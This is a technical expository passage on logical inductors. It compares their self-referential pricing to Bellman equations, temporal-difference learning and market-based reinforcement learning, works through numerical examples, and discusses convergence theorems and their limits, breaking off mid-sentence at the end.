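A trader can profit by buying φ and reselling it later, so the price of φ on one day depends on its likely price on a later day, which in turn depends on its likely price on days after that. Estimating a quantity from a later estimate of it, instead of from its final value, is called *bootstrapping*. Temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a situation is from what happens next, also does this. The chain of estimates can end in a proof or disproof of φ.

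Suppose the deductive process settles each φ_n on day 8n, and two computations provide evidence before then. A quick check finishes by day 2n and a slow check by day 4n. Suppose also that:

- half of the sentences pass the quick check;
- 80% of those that pass the quick check also pass the slow check, compared with 20% of those that fail the quick check;
- 90% of the sentences that pass the slow check turn out to be true, compared with 20% of those that fail it.

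No efficient program can predict the outcomes better than this. The market starts with one mistake, pricing sentences that pass the slow check at 80 cents instead of 90.

This mistake affects the earlier prices. A sentence that passes the quick check has an 80% chance of having a price of 0.80 on day 4n and a 20% chance of having a price of 0.20, so its price on day 2n is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68. By the same calculation, the day-2n price of a sentence that fails is 0.32. On day n, before either check, the price is the average of 0.68 and 0.32, which is 0.50.

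The correction begins with traders that wait for proofs. A trader that pays 80 cents for every sentence that passes the slow check gains 10 cents per share on average, because 90% of these sentences pay $1. This pushes their price on day 4n up to 0.90. A trader can then profit without waiting for a proof by buying sentences that pass the quick check for 0.68 on day 2n and reselling them on day 4n for an average of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76. This pushes their price on day 2n up to 0.76. For sentences that fail the quick check, the price on day 2n rises from 0.32 to 0.34. The price on day n then rises to the average of 0.76 and 0.34, which is 0.55.

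The table shows the prices of a sentence that passes both checks and turns out to be true.

| Day | Latest result | Price with the mistake | Price after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | none | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2n | passes the quick check | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 4n | passes the slow check | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 8n | proof | 1 | 1 |

The correction affects sentences that are still at an earlier stage, not past prices. On day 8,000, for example, the deductive process settles φ_1000. The slow check for φ_2000 and the quick check for φ_4000 have just finished, but neither check for φ_8000 has. If enough sentences have settled by then to correct the price after the slow check, traders can already use the new price to work out what φ_4000 and φ_8000 will sell for at their next stages. The prices of these two sentences can therefore rise on day 8,000, although the deductive process will not settle them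 until days 32,000 and 64,000. The theorems guarantee such adjustments only in the limit.

Before the correction, the market's prices already matched its own expectations. A sentence that passed the quick check cost 0.68, the price the market expected it to have on day 4n, and one that passed the slow check cost 0.80 because the market expected 80% of such sentences to be true. Traders that only resold shares between days n, 2n and 4n had nothing to gain from these prices. The mistake was exposed only because some traders held their shares until the deductive process settled them.

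## How far does the comparison with dynamic programming go?

In the example with the two checks, traders corrected a late price, and the correction then passed back to earlier prices. Dynamic programming is a family of methods that work in a similar way, calculating how good each situation in a multi-stage problem is from the situations that can follow it. The mathematician Richard Bellman popularised its central equation in 1957.

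### Working backwards

Suppose a game starts with a coin toss. Heads leads to room A, where a machine pays $10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Tails pays $1 at once and leads to room B, where the player can either take $2 or try a machine that pays $10 with probability 0.3.

To find out what the game is worth, start at the end. Room A is worth 0.6 × 10 = $6 on average. If the player always takes the $2 in room B, then room B is worth $2. Before the coin toss, the game is therefore worth

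0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (1 + 2) = $4.50.

A player who wants as much money as possible first compares the two options in room B. The machine is worth 0.3 × 10 = $3, which is more than the other option's $2, so room B is worth $3. The game is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (1 + 3) = $5. This method, called *backward induction*, values the last stage first and uses the result to value the stage before it.

Backward induction saves a lot of work when different routes lead to the same situation. In a game of 20 coin tosses where only the number of heads matters, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 231 combinations of tosses made and heads so far. Backward induction calculates one value for each combination and reuses that value for every sequence that passes through it.

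### The Bellman equation

In general, a problem consists of *states*, such as being in room B. On each step, the player receives a reward (possibly zero) and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the player's action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the $2". For a fixed policy, the *Bellman equation* is

v(s) = E[R + γ · v(S′)].

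Here v(s) is the value of state s, R is the reward on the next step, S′ is the next state, and E is the average over everything that might happen on that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of $10 counts as $9 if it comes one step later. The game above has no discount, so γ = 1.

For a player who always chooses the best action, the equation includes a maximum over the available actions a:

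v*(s) = max_a E[R + γ · v*(S′) | a].

The equation without the maximum evaluates a given way of acting, and the one with the maximum finds the best way of acting.

Backward induction needs a last stage to start from, but in many problems the same states can come up again and again. A standard example is a random walk over five states in a row, A, B, C, D and E. The walk starts at C and moves one place left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. Leaving on the right pays 1, and nothing else pays anything. Without a discount, the value of a state is the probability of eventually leaving on the right, and the Bellman equations are

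v(A) = ½ × 0 + ½ × v(B),

v(B) = ½ × v(A) + ½ × v(C),

and so on up to v(E) = ½ × v(D) + ½ × 1. Each value is halfway between its neighbours, so the values rise in equal steps from 0 at the left exit to 1 at the right exit. They are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

A computer can also find these values by using the equations as an update rule. It starts with a guess for every state, recalculates each state's value from its neighbours' previous values, and repeats. Each round of updates is called a *sweep*.

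| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After 1 sweep | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After 2 sweeps | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| After 3 sweeps | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.813 |
| True value | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

All the information comes from the two exits, so the first sweep changes only A and E, which are next to the exits. B and D don't change until the second sweep.

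### Learning without knowing the probabilities

To carry out a sweep, the computer must know the probability of each move. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't need these probabilities. The learner watches actual walks and adjusts its estimate V(s) after every step from a state s to a state s′:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [R + γ · V(s′) − V(s)].

The part in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that takes the latest step into account. The step size α determines how much of this gap the learner closes.

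Suppose all the estimates start at 0.5, α is 0.1, and the first walk goes from C to B to A and then off the left end. The steps from C to B and from B to A have no reward, and the estimates for all three states are 0.5, so the error on each step is 0. On the last step, the error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the estimate for A falls to 0.45. The other four estimates don't change, even though the walk passed through two of those states.

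If the second walk takes the same route, the step from B to A now has an error of 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. The estimate for B falls to 0.495, and then the estimate for A falls to 0.405. The estimate for C doesn't change until a third such walk, when it falls to 0.4995.

A learner could instead use a *Monte Carlo* method, which waits for each walk to end and then moves the estimate of every state on the route towards the actual outcome. After the first walk, a Monte Carlo learner would lower its estimates for A, B and C to 0.45. The outcome affects the estimates of earlier states sooner this way, but the method ignores what the learner already knows. If a thousand earlier walks have shown that B is worth about 0.33, a single unlucky walk from C through B is evidence of little more about C than that it can lead to B. Temporal-difference learning updates C using the estimate for B and ignores the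 bad luck that came afterwards. In practice it has usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on problems that involve chance, though this has not been proved in general.

For a fixed policy, the estimates in a table like this one converge to the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. With a constant step size of 0.1, they get close and then keep fluctuating.

### Prices as values

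The No Expected Net Update theorem has the form of a Bellman equation with no reward and no discount. If R = 0 and γ = 1, the Bellman equation becomes v(s) = E[v(S′)], and the theorem is

P_n(φ_n) ≈_n E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)").

The random walk also fits this form if we fix the value of the right exit at 1 and drop the reward of 1 for leaving there. The value of each state is then the price of a share that pays $1 if the walk leaves on the right.

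| Dynamic programming | Logical inductor |
|---|---|
| State | The prices and proofs available on day n |
| Value of the state | The price of φ_n on day n |
| Next state | The prices and proofs available on day f(n) |
| Reward on the way | None |
| Discount factor | 1, because a dollar counts the same on every day |
| Terminal state | Settlement, with a value of 1 for a proof and 0 for a disproof |
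| Temporal-difference error | The change in price |

The example with the quick check and the slow check is a small tree of this kind. Its corrected prices of 0.90, 0.76 and 0.55 are the values that backward induction would give. For a sentence that passes both checks and turns out to be true, the price rises from 0.55 to 0.76, then to 0.90 and finally to 1. The temporal-difference errors are 0.21, 0.14 and 0.10, which add up to 0.45, the difference between the first price and the final value of 1.

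These errors are also the profits of a trader that holds one share throughout. A trader that could efficiently predict the sign of the errors could profit from them repeatedly, which the logical induction criterion rules out. In temporal-difference learning, a predictable error is likewise a sign that learning is incomplete.

The theorem holds for every deferral function, so it isn't limited to comparing consecutive days. With f(n) = n + 1, today's price must match the expected price tomorrow, as in a one-step Bellman equation. If all the sentences eventually settle, f(n) can also be a day late enough for the market price to have incorporated the result. The later price is then close to 1 or 0, and today's price must match the expected outcome, which is the target that a Monte Carlo method uses.

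### Learners that live by resale

Some learning algorithms directly combine a market with a Bellman equation. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces them back to the "bucket brigade" of the computer scientist John Holland. In his system, simple rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board, and some of these messages are actions. As the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains, a procedure that produces a good output receives a payment and passes some of it back to the procedures that activated it, which pay the procedures before them in the same way. Every step in a useful chain can therefore earn money, even if only the last step produces anything of value.

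The bucket brigade was vulnerable to parasites, procedures that grow rich by activating useful ones while contributing nothing themselves. Eric Baum's "Hayek machine", named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, enforces property rights more strictly. Its only good is the right to act and collect the reward, which the highest bidder buys from the current owner on every step.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a general version of the algorithm:

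1. Each agent, which is a simple program, looks at the current situation and makes a bid no larger than its wealth.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner.
3. The new owner takes an action and keeps any reward that follows.
4. On the next step, it sells the right to act to the next highest bidder.

The owner's profit is the reward plus the next bid minus its own bid. If a bid is an estimate of the value of a state, this profit is the undiscounted temporal-difference error.

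The game with the two rooms shows how the bids approach the right values. In room B, an agent that takes the $2 loses money if it bids more than $2. An agent that uses the machine can bid up to $3 without losing money on average, so it can outbid the first. This competition selects the higher value, as the maximum does in the Bellman equation. If an agent then buys the right to toss the coin for $4, on heads it sells room A for $6 and gains $2. On tails it collects $1, sells room B for $3 and breaks even. It gains $1 on average, so a rival can bid more, until the price reaches $5. In equilibrium, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out, each agent has an incentive to bid the value of the state and to take the action with the highest value.

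Chang, Kaushik and colleagues designed an economy of this kind using auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best solution to the whole problem is a Nash equilibrium of this economy, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. This doesn't by itself show that learning agents will reach that equilibrium.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh group logical induction with these systems as another use of markets to model reasoners with limited computing power. In both cases, an early participant can earn money from a later one long before the final outcome. But in the Hayek machine the money comes from rewards and the owner decides what to do, while a logical inductor's traders only bet on sentences.

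A later essay by one of the two, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, extends the comparison to whole economies, modeled as networks of factories that pass goods to one another and finally to consumers. The price of a factory's output equals the direct benefit from delivering it plus the value of whatever the next factory makes from it. The essay follows a single unit of a good through the network and treats its location as the state, shipping it as the action, and the average price it fetches as the value of the state. Prices then satisfy a Bellman equation, with the benefits collected along the way as rewards.

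The essay argues that this is a real Bellman equation because the shares of output sent to different buyers add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. The weights in a logical inductor's expected later price can't always serve as probabilities. They depend on the prices of sentences such as "the later price is above 0.25" and "the later price is above 0.5". The first price minus the second is the implied chance of a later price between 0.25 and 0.5. On an early day, the first sentence might be priced at $0.50 and the second at $0.60, even though the second implies the first. The implied chance would be −0.1, which is not a probability. Such mistakes disappear in the limit because traders can profit from them, but on any particular day the inductor's "average" of later prices may not be a true average.

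### How the inductor arrives at its prices

The logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues built looks for a fixed point every day, but it doesn't calculate its prices by solving a Bellman equation. The solution to a Bellman equation is a set of values that a sweep leaves unchanged, where a sweep calculates the values of the current states from those of the next states. The inductor looks for prices that its price-adjustment rule leaves unchanged, and that rule changes today's prices according to today's orders, without using tomorrow's prices.

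Repeating the price-adjustment rule is also not guaranteed to reach its fixed point, so the algorithm has to search for suitable prices instead. It never calculates the expected later price to use as today's price.

Proofs affect the prices indirectly too, through the traders' budgets. The step that sets the prices does not use the deductive process. It limits the combined trader's gain for every assignment of truth values, including those that contradict what the deductive process has proved. But a trader with a budget of b dollars may place only orders that keep its losses within b dollars in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out.

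Suppose two traders have budgets of $2 each. One buys two shares of φ at 50 cents and the other sells two at the same price. Each could lose $1, so each can risk only $1 more. If the deductive process then proves φ, the buyer has gained $1 and can now risk $3, while the seller has lost $1 and can still risk only $1. The buyer can then place larger orders, including for other sentences. Buying φ no longer carries any risk, so the budget doesn't limit purchases of φ, and they push its price up towards $1.

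In the random walk, by contrast, the outcome directly changes the estimate for the last state. The learner stores what it has learned in a table of values, whereas a logical inductor stores much of what it has learned in its traders' wealth. This is also how the inductor can learn without returning to the same state. Every new random walk starts at C, so the learner can improve its estimate for C each time. Day 1,000 comes only once, but a trader can apply the same rule to φ_1000, φ_1001 and φ_1002, and its wealth reflects how well the rule has worked so far.

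A logical inductor also has nothing that corresponds to the maximum over actions. Garrabrant and colleagues list among their algorithm's drawbacks that it makes no decisions, not even about which questions to think about next. The right comparison is therefore with the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. The deductive process and the traders follow the same rules however the prices are used, and each price is an estimate of where those rules will lead.

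The two also differ in accuracy. A computer running sweeps can measure how far its values are from satisfying the Bellman equation and stop once the largest gap is small enough. The No Expected Net Update theorem guarantees only that the gap between a logical inductor's current belief and its expectation of its future belief vanishes in the limit.

Small errors can also add up. Without a discount, an error of 0.01 on each of 20 successive steps can put the first value off by 0.2. A proof may be an enormous number of days away, so errors could build up if the theorem only linked each day to the next. The theorem avoids this because a deferral function can jump straight from day n to day 2ⁿ, which leaves a single error that goes to zero as n grows.

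### Why the equation alone does not fix the price

With a discount, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has only one solution. If two lists of values, u and v, differ by at most D in any state, then after one sweep they differ by at most γD, because the rewards are the same for both and cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences between u and v. An update that always brings two lists closer together by a fixed factor is a *contraction*.

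With γ = 0.9, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.9 after one sweep, 0.81 after two and less than 0.1 after 22. If u and v were both solutions, a sweep would leave them unchanged, so their largest difference D would be at most 0.9D, which is possible only if D is 0.

The equation for a logical inductor has no discount, so this argument fails. Suppose the price of φ is 0.7 today and on every later day, and the inductor's expectation of each later price is also 0.7. The equation holds, because today's price equals the expected later price. It would also hold if all these values were 0.2. Adding a discount of 0.9 would rule out both prices, since 0.7 isn't 0.9 × 0.7, but the equation would then be wrong, because with no rewards and no final day its only solution is a price of zero.

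The random walk has no discount either, and its equations still have only one solution. The equations for B, C and D only require each value to be halfway between its neighbours. With those three equations alone, the five values could all be 0.7, or they could rise evenly from 0.1 at A to 0.9 at E. The equations for A and E rule these out because they include the exits, where the values are 0 and 1.

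Only one solution is left. Suppose there were two, and take a state where the gap between them is largest. That gap is the average of the gaps on either side, and neither of those can be larger, so both must be equally large. The same is true of the next states along, and so on until the exit. Both solutions have the same value at the exit, so the largest gap is zero and the two solutions are the same. The argument works because the walk can reach an exit from every state.

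A sentence settles when the deductive process proves or disproves it, and this has the same role as the exit. A price of 0.7 for φ cannot last once φ has a proof. Some sentences never settle, and the equation does not determine their prices. Any further constraint must come from elsewhere, such as their logical relations to sentences that do settle.

The values at the end also have to be correct. The perverse reasoner described earlier satisfies the same equation with the two end values swapped. Similarly, if we swap the exits of the random walk, the values of A to E become 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the equations still hold. The starting state, C, has a value of 0.5 in both cases, so we can't detect the swap from that value alone. For a logical inductor, the weighted theorem rules out such a swap.

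*Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* acknowledges a similar limit. Prices in that model depend on how much consumers value the final goods, and the recursion doesn't determine what consumers should value.

The essay *market logic i* describes a market that resembles a logical inductor but doesn't need settlement. Its traders grow richer by predicting how prices will change from day to day. An outside authority may sometimes permanently fix, or "pin", the price of a good, but this is optional. A rich enough trader could also keep a price fixed by counteracting every trade that would move it.

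In terms of the random walk, such a trader can create an exit and choose its value. If it keeps the price of φ at 70 cents forever, nobody can profit from resale, and the price satisfies the equation whether or not φ is true. *Market logic i* investigates which logic emerges from trading, and a market without settlement may suit that purpose. For a reasoner whose prices should track mathematical truth, it matters that proofs, rather than a rich trader, fix the final price.

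Even with the right values at the exits, a solution can be wrong if the probabilities in the equation are wrong. In dynamic programming, E is usually an average over the true probabilities of the next state, whereas E_n on the right side of No Expected Net Update is the inductor's own estimate. Suppose someone wrongly believes the random walk moves right 70% of the time. Solving the Bellman equations with this figure gives C a value of about 0.93. These values satisfy the equations in every state and are correct at both exits, but the true chance of leaving on the right from C is 0.5.

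A temporal-difference learner would not keep making this mistake, because it learns from the moves that actually occur. A logical inductor combines the two approaches. Its expectation on day n comes from its own prices for statements about day f(n), and those prices could be wrong. But on day f(n), φ_n has an actual price, and the traders that predicted it better have more money to bet next time.

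## Can beliefs that rest on later beliefs all be wrong together?

If expecting to believe something is a reason to believe it, then any belief can support itself, even a false one. Suppose Ann predicts that next week she will be 93% sure of some conjecture. She trusts her future self, so she becomes 93% sure today. Next week she looks ahead another week, makes the same prediction and stays 93% sure. Every prediction she makes about her beliefs comes true, but the same would have happened with any other number, or with the opposite of the conjecture.

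A constant price of 0.7 satisfies No Expected Net Update whether or not the sentence is true, as explained in the comparison with dynamic programming. Ann's case is worse because her prediction causes the later belief that confirms it, so she can't discover her mistake by comparing her prediction with that belief.

A logical inductor doesn't reason like Ann, because it never sets its current price by calculating the price it expects later. But traders who only resell shares can't profit from a pricing mistake that never changes, so the mistake can only be detected using something other than the prices.

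### A gauge that checks itself

Philosophers call a related problem "bootstrapping". In Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000, a driver named Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When she sees that it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. A broken gauge would have seemed just as accurate by this method. Stewart Cohen raised the same problem for the senses in 2002. Someone could "confirm" that their colour vision is reliable by noting that a table looks red, concluding that it is red, and counting this as a success.

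In temporal-difference learning, bootstrapping is only a way of calculating an estimate. A learner that updates its value for state B from its value for state A doesn't conclude that the value for A is accurate. Roxanne, by contrast, mistakenly uses a source's own reports as evidence that the source is reliable.

Taking the self-trust theorems as evidence of accuracy would repeat Roxanne's mistake, since even the reasoner that prices false sentences at 90 cents forever expects its later prices to be fairly accurate. The evidence has to come from comparing prices with proofs, just as Roxanne would need to check her tank with a dipstick. The deductive process can serve as a check because it proves the same sentences whatever their prices, but the check depends on the axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the axioms are consistent, yet consistent axioms can still prove a false sentence,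 and its price will then go to $1.

### Sentences that settle

*Provability Induction* is the theorem that the prices of provable sentences approach $1 long before the proofs are found. It also covers disproofs. If an efficient program can write down the sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and the axioms refute them all, then P_n(φ_n) ≈_n 0.

If a market prices all of these sentences at 93 cents and predicts the same prices later, a trader can exploit it by selling shares and waiting for the sentences to be disproved. The trader doesn't need to know the predicted prices, so agreement between current and later prices doesn't prevent this.

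Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the program that writes down the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many remarkable formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could trust new ones that he was still far from able to prove. His trust came from Ramanujan's record, not from a prediction about what he himself would later believe.

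Provability Induction applies only if all the sentences are provable or all are refutable. For a mixture, the Recurring Unbiasedness theorem allows long stretches of error, because the market may have to price thousands of sentences before the truth value of the first is known. The Unbiasedness From Feedback theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the sentences are far enough apart for an efficient program to work out whether each is true before the next comes up. The average gap between price and truth value then converges to zero.

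For example, suppose it takes 2^i steps to check φ_i. Consider only the sentences for days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. The check of φ_16 takes 65,536 steps, so a trader can have the result by day 65,536, when it next has to bet. Suppose that 40% of these sentences are true, in no predictable order, and the market prices them all at 93 cents. A trader that sells one share each time gains 93 cents on a false sentence and loses 7 cents on a true one, which gives it an average profit of

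0.6 × 0.93 − 0.4 × 0.07 = $0.53.

The trader never has more than one unresolved bet, so its possible losses stay small while its profits grow. The average price has to approach 0.40 to prevent this.

The theorem also applies to only the spaced-out sentences that the market prices above 80 cents, provided that there are infinitely many and a soft indicator picks them out. The market therefore can't offset overpricing some sentences by underpricing others if an efficient rule can tell them apart. But an unbiased price can still be far from the truth about each sentence. A market that prices every sentence in the example at 40 cents is unbiased, although each sentence is worth either $1 or nothing.

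Waiting for results also helps with the ever-larger clusters of sentences described earlier, where the overall proportion of true sentences never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues consider rules that pick only a limited number of sentences in any waiting period, instead of using the overall proportion. If half of the sentences picked by each such rule are true, the market's prices approach 50 cents.

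### Sentences that never settle

If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, no proof will ever show that φ's price is wrong. It still converges, because a trader could profit if the price kept swinging forever. P_∞(φ) denotes the limiting price.

The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Suppose the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, but shares of φ and ψ cost 30 cents each and a share of "φ or ψ" costs 70 cents. A trader buys one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 60 cents and sells one share of "φ or ψ" for 70 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, the shares cancel out in every plausible world and the trader keeps 10 cents. The trader could repeat this every day, so the gap cannot last.

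By the *Non-Dogmatism* theorem, P_∞(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1 if the axioms don't settle φ. It can't be 0 because a trader with $1 could then exploit the market. The trader spends 50 cents on a share of φ once the price is below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once the price is below 25 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than $1. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect infinitely many shares. Since the axioms never refute φ, there would always be a plausible world in which each share is worth $1. The same strategy with ¬φ keeps the price of φ from going to $1.

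Garrabrant and colleagues also show how far from 0 the price must stay. If the axioms don't refute φ, then

P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the number of bits in the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. For a 10-bit sentence, the minimum is C/1,024.

These constraints allow many different prices for φ. For example, take the algorithm that builds a logical inductor and add one more trader, with no budget limit, that buys φ when its price is below 0.70 and sells when it is above, in an amount equal to the gap. If the price settled at 0.60, this trader would buy 0.1 shares a day and gain 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a day in worlds where φ is true. Its gains in those worlds would grow without limit, which the algorithm's price-setting step prevents. The same reasoning applies to every price except 0.70, so the price converges to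 0.70.

The market is still a logical inductor, because the new trader can't lose an unlimited amount to the others. If φ has a 70% chance of being true, none of the new trader's trades loses money on average. For instance, a share bought at 60 cents gains an average of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1 dollars, or 10 cents. An unlimited loss in worlds where φ is false would therefore require an unlimited gain in worlds where φ is true, which can't happen.

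We could just as well have chosen a price of 20 cents for φ. So two logical inductors with the same axioms and the same proofs can disagree about φ forever, while each trusts its own future beliefs. For a sentence that is never proved or disproved, the objection is partly right. Logic and the simplicity of the sentence restrict its price, but within those limits the price depends on the market's design, such as which traders it includes and how much money they have.

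Whether such a price can be *wrong* depends on whether φ has a truth value that the axioms don't determine. Many people would say that some of these sentences do. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. By Non-Dogmatism, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic will therefore never become certain of that consistency, even in the limit.

The remaining doubt has few practical consequences. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds one. If there is no contradiction, the program runs forever, but the price of "the program will stop eventually" never goes to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for any computable function g, the price on day n of "the program will stop within g(n) steps" does go to zero. The inductor stays unsure whether the program will ever stop, but learns not to expect it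 to stop within any period it can calculate.

### A sentence that its own price makes true

The liar-type sentence λ_n is true if its later price is below 0.5. The reversed sentence, σ_n, is true if and only if its own price on day f(n) is *above* 0.5. The deductive process will eventually settle σ_n by calculating that price. The table shows what a trader would gain by buying or selling a share on day f(n) and waiting for the result.

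| Price on day f(n) | σ_n | Gain from buying | Gain from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | false | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | false | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | true | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | true | 0.02 | −0.02 |

A trader that buys only when the price is clearly above 0.5 always makes money, and so does one that sells only when the price is clearly below 0.5. If prices such as 0.3 or 0.7 kept recurring, these traders would exploit the market. For large n, the price on day f(n) must therefore be close to 0, close to 1 or extremely close to 0.5.

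Prices near 0 and near 1 are stable. If a price of 0.98 slips to 0.90, σ_n is still true, so traders have a reason to buy. If a price of 0.02 rises to 0.10, σ_n is still false, so traders have a reason to sell. A price near 0.5 is unstable, because a small rise makes σ_n true and gives traders a reason to push the price up further. The price could stay near 0.5 only if it were just above 0.5 on some days and just below it on others, in a pattern that no efficient trader could predict.

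The logical induction criterion doesn't favour 1 over 0. Suppose all the traders together order "price minus 0.5" shares of σ_n. At a price of $1 they buy half a share, but they can't gain because no share is worth more than $1. At a price of $0 they sell half a share for nothing, so again they can't gain. Both prices meet the algorithm's requirement, and the choice may depend on which one the algorithm tries first.

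The price on day n then follows the price on day f(n). If the price on day f(n) is near 1 for every large n, these sentences are all provable, so by Provability Induction the price on day n also goes to 1. If the price on day f(n) is always near 0, they are all refutable and the price on day n goes to 0.

The Self-Trust theorem holds in both cases. With a threshold of 0.9, it requires the expected product of σ_n's truth value and the soft indicator to be at least about 0.9 times the expected indicator. If the later price is near 1, the indicator is about 1 and the requirement is 1 ≥ 0.9. If the later price is near 0, both sides are about 0. Self-trust requires the inductor to believe that σ_n is probably true *if* its later price will be above 0.9. This is correct because any later price above 0.5 makes σ_n true. An inductor that now prices σ_n near 0 can believe this conditional and still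 expect the later price to be low.

Here, as in Ann's case, the only support for the belief is the expectation of a later belief. But this belief is accurate whether it settles on 0 or 1, because the price makes it true. The choice between 0 and 1 is arbitrary, which matters if someone has a reason to prefer one outcome. A similar problem arises when an agent expects a bad result from an action, so it never takes the action and never finds out whether it was right.

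### How long a mistake can last

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change all its prices on any finite number of days. We could price a list of false sentences at 93 cents for the first trillion days. We could also set the prices of sentences about later prices so that, throughout this time, the market's expected future price for the false sentences is also 93 cents. Its beliefs would all be wrong and support one another for a trillion days, but it would still be a logical inductor. The theorems rule out such mistakes only in the long run.

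We also cannot calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in a provable sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can take any provable sentence φ and any error ε and return a day after which the inductor always assigns φ a probability above 1 − ε.

Suppose there were such a function. For any sentence φ, a computer could then run two searches at once:

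- a search for a proof of φ;
- a search for an error ε and a day after the function's deadline for that error on which φ costs 1 − ε or less.

If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a low price never does. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below $1 by Non-Dogmatism, so the search for a low price eventually succeeds. One of the searches always stops, so the computer could find out whether any sentence is provable. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for axioms as strong as Peano arithmetic. The result applies to every logical inductor, so a better algorithm would not avoid it.

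It rules out one rule for all sentences, but it doesn't rule out fast learning in particular cases. The theorems do imply a certain speed. Provability Induction covers the nth sentence on day n, but we can split a sequence into its odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences and apply the theorem to each half, so the market must eventually learn two sentences a day. The same reasoning works for n² sentences by day n. It doesn't show when either pace begins.

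A guarantee that holds only in the limit is of limited help to anyone who has to use the prices on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues concede this and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In its defence, they compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which combines all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but machine learning often uses the same approach of combining many predictors and giving more weight to accurate ones. They suggest testing whether a market of simple, fast traders works well on a narrow range of problems. Good results would support that market, but they would not establish a limit on how long logical inductors in general can take to become reliable.

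### Why the final prices fail the test

A logical inductor's prices converge. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a market that charged the limiting prices every day from the start would not be a logical inductor, even though those prices might seem to be the best beliefs a logical inductor could have.

The argument uses an infinite string of bits that the axioms don't constrain. There are 2^m possibilities for the first m bits. Exactly one of them is true, so their prices add up to $1 and at least one costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars.

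A trader goes through all these sentences one by one. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheapest sentence about the first 10 bits, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 in some plausible world. For 20 bits, the figure is over a million dollars. The trader's plausible net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound, so it exploits the market.

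In a market with changing prices, the trader might have to sell its shares for less than it paid. It could then lose part of its dollar each day, and its losses could add up.

The essay takes the result as a sign that the criterion is too strict, and proposes two ways to relax it. One is to count a trader's gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The trader in the argument above gets rich in a world whose bits follow the cheapest sentence at every stage, which has probability zero. The other is to require the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity and stay high. This trader is down by $1 most of the time and is rich only on the occasional days when it holds cheap shares of a true sentence.

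A comment on the essay sketches an argument that constant prices would also fail the requirement of lasting wealth. A trader could look for a sequence of ever longer conjunctions, "φ_1", "φ_1 and φ_2", …, whose prices fall at least as fast as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. By spending those amounts, $1 in total, it gets at least one share of each conjunction. If all the sentences are true, it ends up with infinitely many shares worth $1 each and never has to sell them.

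The researcher Abram Demski finds the result puzzling but "far from damning". He suspects it seems troubling because we expect learning to lead towards maximal knowledge. He points out that logical inductors do come to trust their later beliefs more than their current ones. He also describes an unpublished, weaker criterion that some constant markets satisfy.

Demski recalls a theorem, with most of the proof credited to Sam Eisenstat, that if a method of setting prices meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also meets the original one. The theorem may need further technical assumptions. Constant prices can suit one deductive process only if someone chose them with that process in mind, so they show foreknowledge rather than learning. If the theorem is right, relaxing the criterion would admit no new methods that work for every deductive process, but the theorem is hard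 to assess without a published proof.

### Can an inductor trust its own limit?

No Expected Net Update compares today's price with the price on a later day that a program can calculate. The limiting price is not the price on any day, and there may be no way to compute it. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether there is a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic that nevertheless trusts its limit. For every sentence φ, it would have to meet two conditions:

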